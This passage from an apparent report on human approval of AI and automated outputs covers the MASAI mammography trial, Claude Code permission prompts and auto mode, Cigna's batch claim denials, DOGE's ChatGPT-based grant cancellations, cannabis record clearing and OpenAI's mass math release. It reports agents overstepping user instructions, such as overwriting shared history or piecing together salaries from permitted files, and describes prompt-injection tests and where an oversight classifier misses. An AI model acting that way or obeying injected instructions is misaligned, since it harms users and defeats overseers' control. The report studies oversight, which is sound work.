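| AI risk score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
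|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The cases with the top score are close to the marked pile in the worked model, while those with the lowest scores contain far less harm than the model's bundle. The sorter kept two readers for 208 of the 244 cancers, which suggests a sensitivity of 85 percent.

That figure counts only the cancers that somebody found. In earlier studies, the same software gave the top score to 45 percent of interval cancers. If the same was true of the 82 interval cancers in this trial, including them lowers the sorter's sensitivity to about 77 percent. The drop is modest because the radiologists still read the low-scoring images and found cancers there. In the worked model, the approver only skimmed the bundle, so the company greatly overestimated how well its sorter worked.

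A single reading involves much more checking than a bundled approval. A radiologist opened the images of every low-scoring woman, recorded a decision about her, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting with a colleague. The women also had some influence on the outcome, unlike the supplier in the example of the 40 record changes. Of the 440 women whom a single radiologist recalled, 114 were recalled because they had reported a symptom such as a lump.

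A policy similar to a consent agenda would clear everyone with a score of 1 to 7 without a radiologist reading their scans. On the interim figures, this would have saved another 30,464 readings and missed at least 6 of the 244 cancers. At 50 women an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours in this group for each cancer they found. A health service may well think finding a cancer is worth 100 hours, and a company might spend that long to stop a large fraudulent payment, but it probably wouldn't to find one misspelled address. MASAI did not test such a policy, and its good results with one reader are not evidence of what would happen if no radiologist read the scans.

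The second reader in this comparison was also fairly easy to do without. In the standard Swedish procedure, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which may make the second check quicker and less thorough, as Cymek's experiment suggests. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier review in which adding a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If most of those extra cancers were in images that look suspicious, sending the other images to one reader would have missed very few.

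Part of the improvement may have come from the AI marking suspicious spots in the images rather than from sorting them. The trial had no group in which the AI sorted the images without marking them. Approvers using a consent agenda that only separates routine from unusual items should therefore not expect to catch 29 percent more. For a similar benefit, the software would also have to show them which field in a record looks wrong and let them judge it.

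A sorter may fail for a particular kind of harm even when total catches rise. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support this, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A company that looked only at its total catches would not see such a difference.

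### How far readers trusted the scores

MASAI's designers deliberately let radiologists see the AI's score while they read, although researchers who worry about automation bias often recommend hiding such information until the person has decided. The designers expected that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. In effect, they tried to improve the radiologists' decisions by using the way rarity affects judgment.

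The system flagged the riskiest 1.2 percent of examinations, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. This default is the closest thing in the trial to a preselected answer, yet the radiologists, who were experienced specialists, recalled only 38.9 percent of the flagged women. They had good grounds for overriding the default so often. In the interim data, more than a quarter of the flagged women had cancer, a very high rate for screening, but most did not.

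It is harder to tell whether the radiologists trusted the low scores too much. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores caused no harmful automation bias, since the rate of false alarms hadn't changed. But that rate would reveal only a tendency to believe mistaken warnings. A radiologist who believes a mistaken "low risk" score misses a cancer and raises no alarm. This error matters more for a consent agenda, because the label "routine" works like a low score.

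The later count of interval cancers is somewhat reassuring, because misses did not clearly increase overall. But the marks on high-scoring images could have helped radiologists find more cancers while the low scores made them careless with the rest, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Researchers could separate the effects by having radiologists read low-scoring images with the score visible in some cases and hidden in others.

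Trust may also change with experience. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show the AI to be safe, readers could come to rely on it too much. So far, greater trust may have helped. The increase in cancers found was 20 percent in the interim report and 29 percent in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing confidence in the AI may have contributed. But a radiologist who learns that the warnings are usually worth a second look will also learn that the low scores are almost never wrong, and so will tend to pay more attention to scans with warnings and less to scans with low scores.

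Much depends on the quality of the software. Older programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms increased false alarms, and Lång and colleagues write that using the programs in screening could not ultimately be justified. The radiologists who used them had the same final say over recalls as those in MASAI. Poor sorting or poor advice can therefore do damage even when a person makes the final decision.

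### Applying the results to text, code and agents' plans

None of these experiments compared a consent agenda with item-by-item review of AI outputs. The participants looked at images and had to give an answer for each one. An employee who approves an agent's changes may instead see 36 boxes already ticked and one button to approve them all. MASAI shows that specialists can resist a default when they must decide each case, but it doesn't show what people do when they can accept the default for every case without opening any.

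Of these findings, the effect of rarity probably transfers most easily to other kinds of review. It seems to come from people's expectations, and people who read contracts or code also form expectations about errors. The English readers' steady attention is less likely to transfer, because it may depend on their training and on being able to look at an image for as long as they like, and a general employee with other work waiting has neither advantage.

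A direct experiment could randomly assign people to approve the same outputs one by one or in a sorted bundle. Within the bundle, it could also vary whether the boxes start ticked. To distinguish the two catch rates in the worked model, 50 percent for the tired approver and 73 percent with bundling, researchers would need about 70 harmful outputs in each group. If 1 output in 100 is harmful, each group would need 7,000 outputs, or 175 people who each check 40. The number would be larger if people's abilities differ a lot.

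That is affordable, but the bundle itself is harder to study. If only 1 in 450 of its outputs is harmful, researchers would have to show people more than 31,000 outputs per group to include 70 harmful ones. They could save money by making errors more common, for instance by planting a mistake in every fourth output, but participants would then expect mistakes and look for them, as the radiologists did in the laboratory session where they missed 12 percent of the cancers instead of 30. Researchers could still learn which screen design works better, but participants would probably catch a larger share of the errors than people in an office where nearly every output is correct.

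## What records of AI agent use show about approvals

Companies that make AI agents can see how people approve real work, because the software records each approval request and the answer. Anthropic has published several sets of figures for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. The figures cover far more decisions than a laboratory study could, but Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers can leave it running.

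### Four ways to give permission

An agent can show the user each command before running it, and the user approves or rejects it, much as a council might vote on every item separately. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026.

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent reads the code without changing anything, asks questions and then lists the steps it intends to take. One approval covers all the steps, as one vote covers all the items on a consent agenda. But nobody has separated the routine steps from the unusual ones, and the user is approving planned changes rather than finished ones.

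With a standing permission, the user lets the agent carry out a class of actions, such as running a code formatter, without asking again. This resembles a council letting staff sign small contracts more than it resembles a consent agenda, because nobody sees the individual items beforehand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found standing permissions in 16 of 21 agent systems and approval prompts during the work in 15. It also describes a tendency for standing permissions to expand over time and never shrink.

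Finally, a second AI model can approve actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced this as "auto mode" in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Auto mode sorts actions the way a consent agenda sorts items, but those that pass take effect immediately, without a vote. A blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The user takes over if the agent asks, after three blocks in a row, or after 20 in a session.

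The closest match to a consent agenda is a programmer's review of all the agent's changes at the end of a task. At Adobe, for example, agents in auto mode build web pages and engineers review the finished work. Anthropic's approval rates cover prompts and plans, not these final reviews.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

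| Request | Who decides | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| A single action in Claude Code | The user | 3% |
| A plan in Claude Code | The user | 39% |
| An action that Cursor's classifier reviews | A second model | About 4% |

An approval rate alone reveals little about how carefully reviewers checked the requests. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also uses a model to review its agent's actions. The model doesn't tire, yet it approves about 96 percent of what it reviews, almost the same share as Claude Code's users. The similarity is partly luck, because the two figures describe different products and different mixes of requests.

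The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

The high rejection rate for plans, 39 percent, shows that users are willing to refuse an agent's proposals. But a programmer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't show how well users spot dangerous plans.

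Many users have chosen to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Both people who have stopped reading the prompts and people who have carefully read hundreds of harmless ones have a good reason to turn them off.

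Some approval prompts also give users too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to them.

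A company can't detect rubber-stamping from the approval rate alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers stop asking for more information, and whether they catch planted errors. Review time can mislead, since the English mammogram readers sped up during long runs without missing more cancers. Planted errors are a better test because the company knows the right answer.

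### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following split.

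| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers' low catch rate is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97 percent approval rate, because they should have refused every one of these commands.

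Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session testers caught just 17 percent or so of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5 percent, a far steeper decline than in the mammography studies. The decline may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point.

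The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Or they may have been more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for any particular office, though only extreme carelessness could explain the whole gap with auto mode.

The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent (6 of 116) of the ones it allowed. That 5 percent is no better than the rate assumed for a skimmed bundle in the worked model, even though each command appeared in its own prompt. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode stopped alone.

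### What auto mode lets through

Auto mode automatically allows harmless operations, such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. It sends the remaining actions to the second model, a classifier that allows or blocks each one. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad command. This partly addresses the worry that a model that both proposes actions and sorts them will repeat its own misunderstandings.

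The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. By adding a slower check of everything flagged, Anthropic cut false alarms to 0.4 percent, or from about 850 actions to 40, but accepted a rise in missed cases to 17 percent.

A sensitivity of 83 percent is close to the 80 percent in the worked model. But with only 52 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 92 percent.

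In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same error, as Brentwood's earlier plate readers made the new contract look routine.

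Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm and leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

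Some evidence about a rival product, OpenAI's Codex, comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to make 720 such attempts against each system. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded with the checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. For Codex, the success rate was 19 percent with full access and 5.8 percent with its automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about 7 in 10 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

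The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps but points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

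Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but interruptions have increased partly because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead.

People also interrupt agents mostly to get the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger. The records also don't show whether users who turned off the prompts kept watching the screen or left.

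Humans were less involved in harder work. When customers' own agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks. A model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so both figures may be too high. Part of the gap is to be expected, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

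### What companies told the US standards body

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In its reply that March, Anthropic (2026) warned of "consent fatigue", its term for approval fatigue, when an agent takes hundreds of actions per session. Requiring approval for every action would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent, since the person might as well do the task.

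Anthropic wanted to keep approval of single actions where it still helps, but to rely more on plan review, questions from the agent when it is unsure, and warnings before irreversible actions. It acknowledged that plan review works only if plans are short enough to read. It reported that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. This is like a council's staff pulling their own item from the consent agenda because they don't know what the council wants. Such questions can help when instructions are vague, but not when the agent is confidently wrong.

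Anthropic told NIST that, for experienced users, "Oversight has not decreased, it has moved." Five months later, when it announced auto mode as the default, it described users' broad standing permissions and reflexive clicking as part of the same pattern. Both interpretations may be right for different users, but Anthropic used the first to argue against detailed prompts and the second to promote a product that replaces them.

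ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta were also among those that favoured human review of consequential actions, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of more than 80 replies. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. These companies sell business software or services, and few of their customers would want an employee to confirm every step.

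### The argument that agents push people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better prompts will not be enough, because using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. To judge a request, a user must know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what could go wrong. People learn much of this by doing the work themselves. As the agent takes over more of the work, they follow what is happening less closely, and over months or years they may lose the ability to recognize mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

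Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals will make summaries more confident and easier to skim, but even harder to check properly.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve dangerous actions without noticing. The claim about lost skills rests partly on programmers' own accounts and on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility they have not observed.

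One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act while its plan is under way. Claude Code's experienced users have clearly adapted in some way, but the figures don't show whether they now catch more harm.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a form of bundling in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so that the user can judge related actions side by side. Adobe's engineers do something similar. Mitchell and colleagues object to relying on a better screen alone, since no screen can prevent fatigue after hours of reviewing. They also want employers to schedule breaks and rotate reviewers.

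### Asking about fewer actions

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask people only about important actions, so that they can give each one enough attention. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its study of customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions and asked only about the irreversible ones would interrupt its user about twice.

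It is less clear that people would then read the two requests carefully, as Turan's simulation assumes. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent even early in a session. If auto mode had passed its 937 flagged commands to people instead of blocking them, people would have stopped about 160 at that rate. Auto mode's advantage in the experiment came from blocking the commands itself rather than from giving people more time to think. People might respond better to a rare prompt with a clear warning, since the testers' prompts all looked alike, but the experiment didn't test this.

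Asking for approval less often also moves the risk to the step that decides which actions need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block some actions and allow others, and a person decides the rest. The rules classify actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. If the rules wrongly allow a dangerous action, no person reviews it. A reversible action can also have effects that are hard to undo. A company can easily correct a supplier's bank details, for example, but may not recover a payment made to the wrong account because of them.

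Some harm isn't visible in any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere in the agent's work. Anthropic gave NIST the example of an agent with no access to the personnel system that works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent is allowed to read every file, so a sorter that checks each action separately would label them all routine, and a careful person answering one prompt at a time would probably approve them. A reviewer who saw the whole list of files at once would be more likely to notice that together they reveal salaries.

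## Four mass sign-offs of machine-made decisions and content

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved fake commands, so their mistakes did no damage. Mass approvals with real effects are harder to study because organisations seldom publish how they made them. Lawsuits, journalists and public records have revealed a good deal about four: an insurer's denials of medical claims, a US agency's cancellation of humanities grants, California's clearing of old cannabis convictions, and OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics manuscripts. These cases can show how a mass approval goes wrong but not how often, since an approval that caused no trouble would attract little attention.

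### Fifty denials in ten seconds

The health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Its software checks whether the tests and treatments on each claim are ones that Cigna considers acceptable for the diagnosis. If they are, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who can deny it.

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors were denying these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took 10 seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. An extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health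 insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* adds that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

It was sensible for the software to pass the claims that looked routine and set aside those that might be refused, much as California's SB 1120 now requires. But the doctors then signed off on the set-aside claims in bulk. An approver who spends about a second on each flagged item will catch few of the harmful ones, however well the software sorts them.

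Cigna gave its doctors more time for other decisions. In early 2022 it allowed four minutes for a prior authorization (a request to approve an expensive procedure or medicine in advance), according to internal dashboards described in a later ProPublica article that PNHP, a doctors' group, republished. At four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100, which is full-time work for about 60 doctors over the two months.

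If a doctor costs $200 an hour, that is only about $13 per claim. Former employees said the tests and treatments on the PxDx list typically cost a few hundred dollars each. If the average bill was $300, careful review would have been worth its cost if it had corrected about 1 denial in 20. But Cigna would have paid for the review, and patients would have received most of the benefit.

Patients could appeal, but former Cigna employees quoted in an extract from Consumer Action (2023) said the company knew many would pay the bill to avoid the trouble. Paying can be reasonable when a bill is small and an appeal takes hours, so a low number of appeals wouldn't show that the denials were correct.

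Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said the system lets it automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it built the system to speed up approvals of certain routine screenings. Both statements could be true, but they explain the claims Cigna paid, not the ones it denied. ProPublica also saw an internal spreadsheet that listed, under the heading "PxDx", how many cases each doctor had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were denials, and the company didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

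There is therefore good evidence that the doctors worked very fast, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. A simple comparison of codes may be right most of the time, and a careful doctor might have denied many of the same claims.

### What the patients' lawsuit has established

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that the company had not given their claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state regulations require, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case but let some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests), because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*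 (2025).

Some of the dismissed claims had come too late under the time limits in the patients' plans. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* explains that Drozd also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six named plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The three included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna had supported its argument with a sworn statement from one of its own doctors.

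Patients evidently can't always tell whether a denial came from a batch. Those who suspect a careless denial have to sue before they can find out whether they're right.

In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal law on benefit plans and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that leaves two named plaintiffs and the class they hope to represent. After three years, the court case had still not settled whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later in August, shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

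### A yes or no in under 120 characters

In early April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholars, writers and cultural projects, sent notices cancelling grants worth more than $100 million. Its staff had first sorted grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they seemed to relate to subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). People from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, then drew up their own lists, according to LCW's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process*. They searched for words such as "native", "immigrant" and "melting pot", and used ChatGPT to write short explanations of why a grant counted as DEI.

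One of the DOGE staff later testified that he sent ChatGPT each grant in question and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters, as RSN's *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed* recounts.

The prompt did not define DEI, and the words "at all" encouraged a yes for even a slight connection. A history of immigration to Texas, for example, relates to diversity in some way. The keyword search had the same weakness, since "native" could flag a project on native plants. Using both methods therefore gave little protection against false alarms.

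DOGE staff acknowledged that they examined no applications or underlying materials when deciding which grants to flag, CBS News reported. A broad first search would have been reasonable if someone had then read the applications it marked. Judge Colleen McMahon, who heard the grantees' case, found that there had been no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense", according to a passage of the ruling quoted by SDNY Blog. The explanations would have made review quick but shallow, because a sentence of under 120 characters can name a grant's theme but can hardly describe the project well enough for anyone to judge whether the label is fair.

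The NEH's chairperson signed the notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Like the single vote on a consent agenda, the signature gave official effect to a list that other people had prepared. But in May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, so the judge apparently regarded DOGE, not the official who signed, as the real decision-maker.

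McMahon also found violations of the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. These were the main arguments in the plaintiffs' *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026), and the judge accepted all of them. The government had replied that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that DOGE "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt" and defined the criterion. By that reasoning, people who choose what a model should look for are responsible for the sorting, even if they never see how the model applied the criterion to a particular item.

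More careful reading could have rescued grants that had little to do with DEI, but it would have solved only part of the problem. MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reports that McMahon called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". Officials who read every application and then applied the same criterion would have violated the Constitution in the same way. The case is therefore mainly evidence that a batch process can carry out a bad instruction quickly.

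Grantees got their objection heard by going to court. The American Council of Learned Societies lists the original lawsuit as filed on May 1, 2025, so the ruling took about a year. The judge ordered the government to rescind its termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The ruling may have come too late for a scholar who had planned to spend 2025 on a book.

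The public learned about the prompt only because the lawsuit forced DOGE staff to testify and the government to release documents. Krebs, who spoke for the plaintiffs, said they would have counted these disclosures as a victory even if they had lost the case.

### Convictions that nobody challenged

A mass approval can also benefit the people on the list. California's Proposition 64, a 2016 ballot measure, legalized recreational cannabis and allowed courts to dismiss or reduce many old convictions. A 2018 law, AB 1793, was meant to provide this relief without requiring people to ask for it.

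The California Department of Justice's *AB 1793* page sets out the procedure. By July 1, 2019, the department would search the state's criminal records and send prosecutors a list of convictions that might be eligible. Prosecutors then had until July 1, 2020, to compare the list with their local records and notify the court and the public defender's office of any challenges. They could challenge a conviction on the ground that it wasn't eligible or that the person posed an unreasonable risk to public safety. The courts were to clear the convictions that prosecutors didn't challenge.

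This case resembles a consent agenda more closely than the others do. A rule sorted the items, the prosecutors knew what was on the list, and anything they didn't pull was supposed to pass. They also had information that wasn't in the state records. A database search can identify which law a person broke, but a local file may show that the amount of cannabis was larger than the state record suggests.

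The public defender also heard about each challenge and could argue the other side. The people with convictions did not have to do anything or even know that the list existed, whereas in Cigna's case anyone who did nothing was left with the bill.

Prosecutors had a reason to look for convictions that shouldn't be on the list, but it was nobody's job to look for eligible ones that the search had missed. A person whose state record was incomplete could be left out without anyone noticing.

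The main failure came after the deadline for challenges. Even if no prosecutor objects to clearing a conviction, a court has to process the case and someone has to correct the state's database. On December 15, 2021, more than 17 months after the deadline, Attorney General Rob Bonta urged counties to prioritize this work because the database still contained convictions that might be eligible to be cleared (California Department of Justice, 2021).

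Marin County had processed only half of its cases by that March. According to Cal NORML's *AG Bonta Pledges DOJ Help to Clear Past Marijuana Convictions in California*, Bruce Margolin, who directs a branch of the cannabis reform group NORML, reported that a client had suffered consequences from a Marin conviction that should have been cleared. People can look up their own records, but someone who has heard that the state clears convictions automatically has little reason to check. They may not learn that a conviction is still on their record until an employer runs a background check.

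In 2022 the legislature passed a second law, AB 1706, which gave the state until July 2023 to clear the records from its database. The work was still incomplete in 2024. The law required a progress report every quarter from March 2023 to June 2024. Each report had to give the number of cases cleared in each county, the outcome of challenged cases and the number of convictions still potentially eligible (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). The California Department of Justice (2024) describes its report for the first quarter of 2024 as the fifth of six.

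These reports were possible because the state had listed in advance the records that might need to change. Officials could compare the list with the database and see what was unfinished. Cigna's patients had no such list, and half of the named plaintiffs in their lawsuit could not show that they had been in the batch.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing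 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

In its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI reports that it consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results and had many of the proofs checked by computer. The announcement does not mention people reading each manuscript beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

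OpenAI thus approved the batch first and left much of the checking to its readers. A spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Mathematicians treat their own preprints similarly, but they post far fewer at once than OpenAI's 722.

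Anyone could object, but doing so took the right training and a lot of time. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said that the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, about 42 percent, had computer-checked proofs. At a week each, checking the other 419 would take one specialist about eight years. An association of professional mathematicians complained that nobody in the field had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

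Mathematicians can ignore papers that don't interest them, but this is harder for someone who has spent three years on one of the 372 problems and now needs to know whether a manuscript has solved it.

The three withdrawals give only a lower limit on the number of errors, since few people could have read much by the second day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more would probably turn up. He wasn't surprised that one error had spread to three papers.

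Such connections also affect how to count failures in a batch. The three withdrawn papers count as one mistake, and a reader who found it in one paper could have traced it to the others if the papers stated clearly what they relied on. An approver who sees only a list of titles would have no reason to suspect that a mistake in one paper affected the other two.

### What a computer-checked proof adds

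The computer checks used Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a step that depends on a sign error won't pass. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, but this is very weak evidence that the checks worked. More than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean proof, so a single random error would probably have affected only manuscripts without one anyway. The better reason to trust Lean is that it checks every step equally strictly, however long the proof is.

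However, Lean checks a proof only of the statement that someone typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to type this into Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

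That slip would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would be obvious. A slip that leaves the hard cases out of the typed version is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of something much easier than the theorem in the paper.

Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena blog. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One manuscript, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The blogger finds the corollary impressive, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the computer had checked the main result.

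Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November 12, people had still not tested many of the files systematically, though the blogger had no reason to expect them to fail.

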